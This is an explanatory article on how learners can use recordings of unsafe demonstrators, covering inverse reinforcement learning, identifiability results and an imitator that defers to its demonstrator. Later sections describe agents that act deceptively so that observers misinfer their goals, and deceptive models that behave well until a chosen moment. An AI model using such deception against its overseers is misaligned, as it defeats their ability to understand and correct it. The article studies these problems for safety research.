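# Learning from dangerous demonstrators: can an agent become safer by watching unsafe behaviour?

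## The problem of learning from a demonstrator known to be dangerous

Many autonomous machines, including robots, driving software and chatbots, learn part of their behaviour from recordings of another agent, called the demonstrator, which may be a person or a machine. Usually the demonstrator is good at the task and the learner copies it. The problem is harder when the trainers know that the demonstrator causes harm, for example by crashing the car or insulting the user. The learner might use such recordings to find out what to avoid, but it might also pick up the harmful behaviour. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues, 2019) describes a "dangerous demonstrator" whose objective the learner often does not know. It uses the term avoidance learning for the task of pursuing one's own reward while avoiding the demonstrator's behaviour.

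Recordings of bad behaviour are attractive mainly because they already exist. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, give the examples of black-box data from crashed vehicles and toxic chatbot outputs that users report. Good recordings may not exist at all, and Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025) study that setting in *No Experts, No Problem*. When no failures have been recorded, people can stage them. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, observe that a non-expert with a safe simulator can often produce several kinds of failure easily. They had 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot considerately around people, and they added 59 failures. For safety, they recorded the failures in a simulator, where they made the robot run into people, follow them or stand next to them.

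It is also much easier to mark a recording as bad than to write down what is bad about it. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gives the examples of toxicity in conversation and surgical robots, where a step-by-step score for harm would be very hard to specify. A recording marked as bad is an undesirable demonstration (papers also say non-preferred, undesired or failed). An avoidance signal is whatever the learner extracts from that recording to steer away from the behaviour, such as a penalty or a lowered probability for certain actions. *UNIQ* (2024), which proposes one method for learning from such recordings, warns that a system might misinterpret bad demonstrations and learn harmful actions from them.

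Whether recordings of a dangerous demonstrator are worth using depends on three questions. The first is whether the learner does less harm after studying them, and how much of its ability at the task it loses. The second is whether the avoidance carries over to situations the recordings don't cover, since the learner might avoid only what it saw. The third is what the demonstrator was trying to do. The same harmful act supports different lessons depending on the demonstrator's aims, so every method needs information or assumptions about them.

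### A map with three exits

In one example, a start cell opens into a hall with three exits, which lead to a goal, to lava and to a pit. The learner has to reach the goal without entering the lava or the pit, either of which would destroy it. Every recording of the demonstrator shows it walking from the start through the hall and into the lava. The demonstrator never takes the exit to the pit in these recordings, so they contain no evidence that the pit is dangerous, or even that it is a pit.

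A state is the agent's situation at one moment, which on the map is the cell it stands in. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as taking an exit. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the example of a vehicle, where the state includes speed and direction, and braking is an action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. In the hall, the demonstrator's policy appears from the recordings to give the lava exit probability 1. A learner that knows nothing might give each of the three exits probability one third.

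The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the return is the total reward over a whole run. Many definitions of return, including the one in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts as 0.81. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and reward, adjusting its policy to raise its expected return.

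If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the demonstrator's return is 0, but so is the return of an agent that never leaves the start cell. The same problem arises in the grid worlds of Venuto and colleagues, where walking into lava and running out of time both end the run with no reward. To distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones, we need a second measure, the cost, which counts harm or rule-breaking separately from reward. On the map, the lava and the pit each have a cost of 1, so an agent that picks its exit at random has an expected return of 1/3 and an expected cost of 2/3, ignoring discounting. Burnwal and colleagues state the aim of safe learning as getting the highest expected return while keeping the expected cost under a fixed limit.

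Occupancy describes where a policy spends its time. Each walk on the map has three moments, so the demonstrator spends a third of its time at the start, a third in the hall and a third in the lava. The random agent also spends a third at the start and a third in the hall, but only a ninth in each of the places beyond it. Venuto and colleagues compute occupancy over states alone, while Jang and colleagues compute it over pairs of state and action. The choice matters in practice because a roadside video shows where a car went but not what the driver did with the pedals.

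To measure how far apart two occupancies lie, both of these papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is 0 if P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is not quite a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping P and Q changes the answer. With the demonstrator as P and the random agent as Q, it comes to one third of log 3, or about 0.37. With the two swapped it is infinite, since the random agent sometimes reaches the goal or the pit and the demonstrator never does.

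Imitation learning trains a policy to behave as a demonstrator does. Gammelli and colleagues describe two main approaches. Behaviour cloning uses recordings of the expert to train the policy to predict which action the expert would take in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing, then looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. If the demonstrator turns into the lava on the map, a cloned policy reproduces the turn, and the inferred reward favours entering the lava. Ordinary imitation assumes that the expert's behaviour is at least good, and a dangerous demonstrator violates that assumption.

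Another weakness of cloning, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, is that small errors accumulate when a cloned policy runs, until the learner reaches situations that the expert's recordings hardly cover and has to guess. A learner that avoids its demonstrator leaves the recorded situations on purpose, rather than drifting out of them by accident as an imitator does. On the map, the first turn that keeps it out of the lava takes it somewhere no recording shows.

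The same terms apply to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. When the examples are transcripts and the model learns to predict them word by word, fine-tuning is behaviour cloning.

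### Four demonstrators who end in the lava

Very different demonstrators could have produced the recording of that walk, including one that seeks the harm. The demonstrators in Venuto and colleagues' work, for example, take the shortest path to the lava because the experimenters trained them with the lava as their goal. Recordings of a harm-seeking demonstrator are good evidence of where the harm is, but they also include the start and the hall, so a learner that avoided every recorded cell could never set out. Staged accidents are also harm-seeking demonstrations. In Shiarlis and colleagues' work, whoever drove the simulated robot into simulated people did so deliberately, even though the researchers labelled the runs as failures.

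An indifferent demonstrator does its task well and ignores the harm. Burnwal and colleagues build this into their definition of a non-preferred recording, which must have a high return and break the safety limits by a large margin. Their example is a driver who runs red lights. On the map, the indifferent demonstrator may have had only the task of leaving the hall by the nearest exit, which happened to be the one with the lava. Much of what such a demonstrator does is worth copying. The driver who runs red lights still steers, keeps to the lane and arrives, so a learner that tried to differ from that driver in every respect would also be dangerous.

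Another kind of demonstrator attempts the right task and fails. On the map, it walks correctly from the start to the hall, then takes the wrong exit. Beginner drivers and people who operate robot arms produce such recordings. Shiarlis and colleagues point out that nobody knows at the outset whether the whole course of action was wrong or only a single feature of an otherwise good attempt. More recent work tries to find where the run went wrong. *CARF* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a failed robot run into stretches that made progress, which the learner should imitate, and stretches that brought on the failure, which it should avoid, and leaves out the ambiguous remainder. The dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) likewise criticises methods that treat every step of a failed run as equally bad, because they throw away the correct parts.

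The lapsing demonstrator is safe nearly all the time, but the recording comes from the one day in about a thousand when it did not reach the goal. Its lapses are hard to learn from because they are rare and usually nobody has marked them. A collection of its runs is unlabelled data, which Jang and colleagues treat as a mix of safe and unsafe behaviour in an unknown proportion. The proportion matters because a lapse that occurs once in a thousand runs may not appear in a sample of fifty.

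A real driver can mix these types, for example by being indifferent about speed limits, clumsy at parking and careful at crossings. The recording alone doesn't show which type produced it, because all four types produce the same sequence of three cells on the map. That information has to come from whoever collected the data or from other recordings of the same demonstrator, or it has to be assumed.

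### Keeping away, inferring, and training with a label

The most direct way to use a dangerous demonstrator is to avoid behaving like it. *UNIQ* presents its algorithm as the reverse of standard imitation, maximising the statistical distance between the learner's policy and the undesirable one. But distance alone can't distinguish good behaviour from a different kind of bad behaviour. On the map, a learner that always walks into the pit is exactly as far from the demonstrator as one that always walks to the goal. To prefer the goal, the learner also needs either its own reward or unlabelled data that contains some good behaviour. Jang and colleagues add that the KL divergence has no upper bound, so an algorithm that tries to maximise it can become very unstable. If a learner on the map walks into the lava 999 times in 1,000 and reaches the goal once, the KL divergence of its occupancy P from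 the demonstrator's occupancy Q is already infinite, so the learner gains nothing more by staying out of the lava.

A less direct use is to infer a reward or a cost from the behaviour and then plan with it. Burnwal and colleagues train a model to estimate how likely each state-action pair is to belong to non-preferred behaviour, and they use the estimate as a cost. Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour, which Shiarlis and colleagues call a key difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. Either a liking for lava or a dislike of the hall would explain the demonstrator's walk. However, an inferred cost can in principle apply to places that the demonstrator never visited. For example, if the exits to the lava and the pit both carry a warning sign, a learner that attaches the cost to the sign will avoid the pit too, but one that attaches it to heat will not.

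One can also label the bad recordings and train the learner on them, so that it practises the bad behaviour as an answer to a particular request. Gammelli and colleagues describe a version from robotics in which the policy receives a description of an outcome along with the state, and learns which actions go with which outcome. Recordings of mediocre or failed runs then become usable, because each one shows how to get the result it got. When the robot is put to work, its operator asks for a good result. In the fine-tuning of a language model, the label can be a sentence in the prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or permits it, and the operator leaves the sentence out after training. Either way, the method depends on what the policy does under a request that differs from the one in the bad recordings. On the map, every recording carries the label "lava", so a learner trained only on these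 recordings has no example of what to do when somebody asks for the goal.

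## Theory: what bad behaviour reveals depends on what the demonstrator wanted

To infer a reward from the walk into the lava, a learner has to assume something about how the demonstrator's goals lead to its actions. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator earns as much reward as it can, so no other walk would have earned more. Many different rewards fit this assumption. Lava could be worth 1 or 100 to the demonstrator, with everything else worth 0. The reward could also be 0 everywhere, since every walk would then be equally good.

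*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats much of this ambiguity as harmless or resolvable. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, for instance, doesn't change the order of the demonstrator's preferences. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. The paper focuses on the ambiguity that arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is, which can remain however many environments the observer sees.

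### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann split the demonstrator into two parts. The reward R is what it wants. The planner p is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and mistakes. The policy π is the planner applied to the reward:

π = p(R).

The observer sees only π. As a simplification, the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so more recordings could add nothing.

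Even then, any reward R fits the behaviour, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward it receives. On the map, the demonstrator might want the goal, the pit or nothing, and have a planner that sends it into the lava regardless.

A more troubling case arises when both the planner and the reward change sign. For any planner p, define its negative by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p finds the policy with the highest return, −p finds the one with the lowest. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act alike. For example, one demonstrator might receive a reward of 1 in the lava and try to maximise its reward, while another receives −1 there and tries to minimise its reward. They take the same exit on this map and would make the same choices on every other map.

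The obvious reply is that the second demonstrator is far-fetched and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The pair (−p, −R) needs only two more minus signs than (p, R), so a preference for short programs hardly favours either. They also construct three degenerate explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

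- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else
- the same planner and reward with both signs reversed.

They argue that a sensible explanation is longer than these because it also has to specify which acts were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Their example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts the price people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to state by how much.

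This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. The sensible explanation, even if long, might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and then the degenerate ones would have no advantage. Another objection is that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where it has worked well. A physicist could also "explain" the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happened. But neither objection rules out the change of sign. A double negation in a law of physics is harmless because the predictions stay the same. A learner, however, keeps only R and discards the planner, so if it has picked −R by mistake, it will pursue the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted.

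Regret is the return an agent loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner chooses, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the behaviour. They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot get from observing behaviour.

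### What the standard assumptions settle

Most methods make such an assumption in the form of a behavioural model, a fixed rule that connects rewards to policies. One common model is optimality. Another is Boltzmann rationality, in which the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes a and then acts as well as possible. Such a demonstrator usually takes good actions and sometimes takes poor ones, and a lower β makes it more random. A third model, maximum causal entropy, has the demonstrator maximise its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

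Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a demonstrator's policy under each model of its behaviour. If the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, all the rewards that fit its policy rank every possible policy in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless in that environment. If the demonstrator is optimal, the fitting rewards all have the same best policies but can rank the other policies differently.

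None of these guarantees carries over to a changed environment. Suppose the lava exit on the recorded map always leads to the lava. Then we can't learn from the demonstrator's behaviour how much it would value taking that exit and reaching the goal. If the learner's own map has a slippery floor, and the exit leads to the goal once in a thousand times, that unknown value matters, and it could be large enough to outweigh everything else. Skalse and Abate prove that, after any change in how actions lead to states, two rewards that fit the recorded behaviour equally well can be as far apart as rewards can be.

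The same happens with the discount factor. Any reward that fits a demonstrator with a factor of 0.9 still fits after adding a penalty of 9,000 for entering the hall and a bonus of 10,000 for leaving it. The bonus comes one step later, so the demonstrator values it at 9,000, which cancels the penalty. A learner with a factor of 0.89 values the bonus at 8,900. If it maximises this reward, it expects to lose 100 by setting out, so it stays in the start cell. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the problem to demonstrators whose discount factor isn't constant, which is often true of humans.

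These results assume that the observer has the right behavioural model, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models are known to be wrong in most applications. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the effect of such errors using a distance between rewards. It runs from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, the distance between a reward and its negative. A wrong value of β does not add to this distance. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true one. These worst cases depend on odd rewards like the one with the fine and the bonus. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid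 some of these cases, provided the true reward is not excluded.

An observer who only wants to know the demonstrator's best policy can tolerate more error in its model of the demonstrator. The Boltzmann model then works for any demonstrator that gives every action some chance and takes the best action most often. Someone who aims for the goal and slips one time in ten meets this condition. If the demonstrator has misread the map and takes the lava exit nine times in ten, the condition fails and the observer will conclude that the demonstrator wants the lava.

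Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this might work if the learned planner is required to be near-optimal and the demonstrator has the same bias across many tasks. The evidence came from simple simulated problems without human demonstrators. Requiring a near-optimal planner rules out the perfect minimiser, so the requirement is itself a normative assumption. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but less so for a demonstrator chosen because it behaves badly.

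### Three explanations of the same walk

Bayes' rule shows how much the learner can infer from recordings alone. Suppose the learner starts with three hypotheses about the demonstrator on the map, each with probability one third. The demonstrator may seek the lava for its own sake. It may be fetching something that lies there, with no interest in the harm. Or it may aim for the goal but slip one time in ten and land in the lava when it does.

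A walk into the lava has probability 1 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under slipping. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by its likelihood once per walk, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If every recorded walk ends in the lava, the probabilities are as follows.

| Walks seen | Seeks the lava | Fetches something there | Aims for the goal and slips |
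|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% | about 1 in 20 billion |

Ten walks almost rule out slipping, but they leave malice and indifference equally likely, and so would a million. Each walk is equally likely under both explanations, so the learner's odds between them never change. If it had started out thinking indifference a hundred times more common than malice, it would still think so.

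The near-certainty about slipping depends on how the trainers collected the walks. If they filmed a hundred walks and kept the ten that ended in the lava, every walk they kept ends there whatever the demonstrator wanted. All three likelihoods are then 1, and the probabilities stay at one third. Black-box data from crashed vehicles has the same problem because it leaves out uneventful drives. The calculation also assumes that slips are independent. A demonstrator who wrongly believes that the lava exit leads to the goal will take it all ten times, despite wanting the same thing as one who slips.

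Recording the demonstrator on a changed map can separate malice from indifference. If someone moves the object to the goal and films another walk, a demonstrator that was fetching the object goes to the goal, and one that seeks lava goes to the lava. More environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but they cannot distinguish the perfect minimiser from the lava-seeker, because both would take the same route on the new map as well.

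### What each explanation permits

If the demonstrator wants the opposite of what we want, the learner can infer the demonstrator's reward and maximize its negative. Changing the sign of a reward changes the sign of every policy's return, so the demonstrator's worst policy becomes the learner's best. This works only if the demonstrator's preferences are opposed to ours in every respect. For example, if a demonstrator seeks out lava but also prefers short routes, reversing its reward would teach the learner to avoid lava but also to prefer long routes.

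To reverse a demonstrator's preferences, the learner must also know what the demonstrator would like least, and optimal behaviour reveals only what it likes best. A demonstrator that sometimes made mistakes would reveal more. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 took the lava exit in 80 walks out of 100, the pit exit in 15 and the goal exit in 5. The logarithms of the ratios between these counts show that it values the lava 2.8 higher than the goal (log 16) and the pit 1.1 higher than the goal (log 3). Reversing these values ranks the goal first, the pit second and the lava last. The demonstrator on the map always walks into the lava, so its recordings don't show whether it prefers the pit or the goal.

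If the demonstrator was attempting the right task and failed, the learner should keep its goal and change the execution. Reversing a correctly inferred goal would send the learner away from the place both of them want to reach. Armstrong and Mindermann make the underlying point about economists who read preferences from choices: failing to achieve an achievable goal does not imply that the person wanted to fail. (Inverse reinforcement learning from failure, the method of Shiarlis and colleagues, works from recordings that people have already sorted into successes and failures.)

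Mistaking a person's weakness for a preference does harm outside grid worlds too. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes an experiment in which people clicked on links because they had trouble finding the information they wanted. A system that treated those clicks as preferences would give them more of the same trouble. In the paper's own simulation of video recommendation, a system with full information about its users chose the video they were most likely to watch. Users finished about 77% of the videos but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of around −2.4. When a system instead chose the video they would most enjoy, they finished only 46%, with an average reward of around +3.

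If the demonstrator was indifferent to the harm, its reward contains no information about harm, so neither the reward nor its negative is a guide to safety. The demonstrator would have taken the same route if the lava had been sand. Someone outside the recording has to tell the learner that the lava is harmful. The learner can then copy much of the rest, including how the demonstrator found its way through the hall. Methods that learn a cost function from labelled recordings depend on this kind of outside judgement.

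Once the trainers have said that the lava is harmful, the learner should avoid it under all three hypotheses. The learner also has to decide whether to avoid the demonstrator's other habits, copy them or adopt its goal, and that decision depends on what the demonstrator wanted.

The learner cannot tell whether the pit is dangerous in any of these cases. If the demonstrator was seeking lava, the learner can infer at most that it did not prefer the pit or the goal to the lava, so reversing its reward gives no reason to choose between the pit and the goal. If the demonstrator was on an errand, the learner finds out where the object was, but the errand would be the same whether the pit was harmless or deadly. If the demonstrator was aiming for the goal, the learner can infer that the pit was not the goal, but this would also be true of an empty room. In that case the learner can head for the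 goal, and it needs to know whether the pit is safe only if someone blocks the goal exit.

### Demonstrators that know they are being watched

So far, we have assumed that the demonstrator acts as if unobserved. A demonstrator that knows about the learner may act differently, sometimes for good reasons. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a person who wants a robot to learn the person's objective. Acting like an expert may not be the best way to teach the robot, because the most efficient actions may not be the most informative. On the map, a helpful demonstrator could walk up to the pit, point at it and turn back. An expert heading for the goal would never do that, but the learner would learn more about the pit from it than from any number of walks into the lava.

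A hostile demonstrator can use the same freedom to mislead. Research on this comes mostly from security, where the demonstrator is the one to protect and the observer is the adversary, but the mathematics is the same when the roles are swapped. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), a radar deliberately chooses responses slightly worse than its best so that an observer reconstructs its strategy badly.

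Acting randomly does little, on its own, to hide what a demonstrator wants. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies an algorithm that acts as randomly as it can while still earning a required minimum return. The paper proves that, for any minimum above what purely random behaviour would earn, an observer who knows the agent's occupancy and uses maximum causal entropy inference will recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The added randomness only changes how strongly the agent's choices follow its reward, which is the one error this kind of inference tolerates. In the paper's experiments, ten recordings were enough for an observer to infer a reward whose best policy did almost as well as the true optimum.

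Misleading behaviour hides the true reward much better. Chirra and colleagues gave the agent an additional "anti-reward" for visiting places that its real optimal policy avoids, again subject to a minimum return. Even when the observer knew the agent's exact occupancy, the correlation between the inferred and the true reward fell to 0.03 and 0.05 in two grid worlds, though it was 0.30 in randomly generated environments. Observers who knew about the deception grouped the places that the agent visited and inferred a reward from one group, chosen either at random or because the agent spent most time there. They did worse than observers who took the behaviour at face value. These were only two simple countermeasures, so a better one may exist.

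A demonstrator can also deceive an observer while giving up little reward. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, distinguish three aims of deception: leading the observer to any false conclusion about the reward, leading it to one particular false conclusion, or making the truth and a falsehood look equally likely. They simulated a network of five agents, some real and some decoys, where the observer tried to identify the real ones from inferred rewards. All three forms of deception misled the observer while the system kept at least 98% of its best possible reward. Increasing the weight on deception did not always help. With one real agent, an observer using a neural network picked it out in all 100 runs when the weight was 0.3, in none at 0.4, and in 42 at 0.9.

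This is a serious weakness for avoidance learning. If a demonstrator wants the learner to come to harm, and knows that the learner will avoid whatever it does, it can walk to the goal whenever it is recorded, and the learner will then keep away from the goal. In the Bayesian calculation, the likelihood of a walk now depends on what the demonstrator believes about the learner, so a walk into the lava is no longer good evidence that the demonstrator likes lava. Data from crashed cars is fairly safe from this problem, since few drivers crash in order to misinform, but recordings of an adversary who knows how they will be used are vulnerable to it.

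### What a human label adds

One could reply that none of this matters much in practice, because someone has marked the recordings as bad, so the learner has more than the behaviour to go on. Gorman and Armstrong make this point more generally, writing that learning human values must be "at least semi-supervised", with normative assumptions serving as the labelled examples. One such assumption is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing.

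A label settles the question of sign, because a learner that knows the walk was bad can use the labeller's judgement of the outcome instead of the demonstrator's. It then doesn't need to decide whether the demonstrator was maximising R or minimising −R. It needs to know the demonstrator's aims only if it also uses the rest of the recording.

But the label applies to the whole walk, and the learner needs to know which part was harmful. The walk covers three cells, and at least one of them must be harmful. It could be any one cell, any two or all three, which makes seven possibilities. If the trainers add a walk from the start through the hall to the goal and mark it as safe, the learner can rule out the start and the hall, leaving only the lava. A good recording that resembles the bad one is therefore more useful than another copy of the bad one.

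The labelled walks still don't show whether the harm goes with the lava's heat or with its warning sign, so the learner can't tell whether to avoid a pit with the same sign. A person could remove the doubt by marking the exact moment and feature, but then the trainers would again have to specify what is bad, which the recordings were supposed to make unnecessary.

Labels also reflect the judgement of whoever made them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Labellers would probably disagree more about a chatbot's tone than about a robot that drives into a person.

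### Carefulness as evidence of how bad an outcome is

A learner may know what is harmful without knowing how harmful it is. It needs to know the severity to trade risk against reward, but ordinary behaviour reveals little about it. A person may take the same path around a puddle as around a cliff edge. Once the penalty is large enough to justify the detour, making it a thousand times larger doesn't change the behaviour that the learner observes.

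Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, propose looking at how careful the demonstrator is. They point out that young animals learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's reaction, without seeing the predator kill anything. Their test was a grid of four by six cells with a cliff along one side and a goal at the end of the cliff. Each move could go wrong and send the agent in a random direction. The agent chose a direction and a level of carefulness c, and the chance of the chosen move was

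1 − 2^(−c).

That is 50% at level 1 and 99.9% at level 10. The penalty for a move increased linearly with c.

A simplified calculation shows how a demonstrator's chosen level of care reveals the size of the loss they want to avoid. Suppose every failed move ends over the cliff, with a loss of D, and each level of care carries a loss of 1. Going from level c − 1 to level c reduces the chance of falling by 2^(−c), so it is worthwhile only if D is greater than 2^c. Stopping at level 3 therefore implies a loss between 8 and 16, and stopping at level 9 implies one between 512 and 1,024. Each additional level of care doubles the implied loss.

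Hanslope and Aitchison first applied a standard method that doesn't account for carefulness to 10,000 simulated runs. It found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. When they included 14 levels of carefulness, 100 runs by a simulated expert were enough to recover the severity of the penalty. One author then played ten runs by hand, holding a key down for longer to be more careful. The rewards inferred from these runs varied considerably from cell to cell but still captured the severity of the fall.

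This is a small demonstration in favourable conditions. The human player knew the environment and the purpose of the study, and the learner received carefulness as an explicit input. The baseline differed in more than the carefulness signal, because its moves never went wrong. Hanslope and Aitchison acknowledge that a robot watching people would have to infer care from something like the speed of their movements. People also slow down because they are tired or lost.

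Their demonstrators were also experts who wanted to avoid the cliff. How much a dangerous demonstrator's caution reveals again depends on what it wants. One that is trying to reach the goal may slow down beside the lava before it slips, which would distinguish it from one that walks straight in. It may also slow down as it passes the pit, which would be evidence about a place it never enters. An indifferent demonstrator is careful only about what it minds losing. A driver who runs red lights may brake hard for a pothole but not for a pedestrian crossing, and a learner that measured danger by that driver's caution would rate the pothole as the greater risk.

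## Theory: what imitation guarantees when the demonstrator is sometimes dangerous

A learner can copy its demonstrator's behaviour even if it cannot work out what the demonstrator wanted. A perfect copy behaves the same way in every situation, so the learner doesn't need to guess whether the demonstrator was malicious, careless or clumsy. But the copy also repeats the demonstrator's lapses at the same rate, even when the demonstrator is safe often enough to make imitation seem reasonable.

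### A one-in-a-billion lapse

Suppose the demonstrator does something disastrous with probability one in a billion at each step, independently of what happened before. The chance that it gets through a billion steps without a lapse is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

so it lapses at least once with probability of about 63%. Over a million steps the probability is only 0.1%.

The imitator faces the same odds as the demonstrator over the same number of steps, but it may take far more steps. A person who makes one decision a second for 16 hours a day needs about 48 years to make a billion decisions, while a thousand copies of an imitator working at that pace need about 17 days.

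Real imitators are also inexact, and the recordings they learn from may not include the demonstrator's rare lapses. A learner that has seen a thousand steps without a lapse can hardly distinguish a lapse rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Most of the theory of imitation assumes that the world restarts after a failure, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop that assumption. Their imitator learns while it acts, and it can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. At each step it does the following:

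1. It holds a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule on the actions that the demonstrator itself chose.
2. It keeps a top set of plausible models. A model belongs if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as plausible, itself included. A smaller α lets in more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
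4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

For example, the top set in the hall on the map might contain three models.

| | Goal | Lava | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Imitator acting alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The imitator walks to the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise asks the demonstrator. If model A is true, the demonstrator enters the lava 10% of the time when asked, so the total risk is 4%, compared with 10% when the demonstrator always acts. In this example, learning more about the demonstrator makes the imitator more dangerous, because once it has seen enough to rule out B and C, it stops asking and walks into the lava 10% of the time.

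As long as the true model stays in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Counting the times when the imitator asks for help, an action is at most twice as likely at any one step as it would be under the demonstrator. Small differences can still accumulate over many steps, as they do in behaviour cloning, so Cohen and colleagues also needed results about whole runs.

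They tested the method on a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients and a client quits after clear evidence of wrong recommendations. The imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which brought a request. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

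### What the bounds promise

The first theorem limits the asking. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, |A| is the number of actions and w is the starting weight of the true model, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but the imitator may still ask infinitely often. For instance, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be finite but the expected number of questions would be infinite.

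A second theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model never leaves the top set. The main safety result is that, if the true model stays in the top set, then over a fixed number of steps an event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as its probability with the demonstrator acting throughout approaches zero.

The imitator's probability may fall much more slowly than the demonstrator's, because the bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm. If all the travel agency's models started with equal weight, the formulas show that the true model stays in the top set with near certainty, but the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The safety bound then falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than 1 in N, where N has more than ten quintillion digits. The theorem gives no useful limit for a one-in-a-billion event,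 even though the simulated imitator did well.

In the discussion of his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021), Cohen was 75% confident that the algorithm could keep the risk of catastrophe close to the demonstrator's, and that only the proof technique was too weak to show this.

The number of questions may be harder to reduce. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case with N equally plausible models, only one of which is correct. The wrong ones make dangerous predictions at different moments, so the imitator has to ask about all N decisions. Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong models, since at least half would probably fail to predict the first paragraph of text. Christiano was more worried about models that predict perfectly until a chosen moment. If specifying the right model takes 100 more bits than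 specifying a deceptive one, there could be about 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive models to rule out.

The theorems also assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. The safety theorem further assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Neither assumption requires the demonstrator to be safe. If the demonstrator enters the lava in most runs, entering the lava is not an unlikely event, so the theorem does not protect against it.

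### An adviser that never enters a trap

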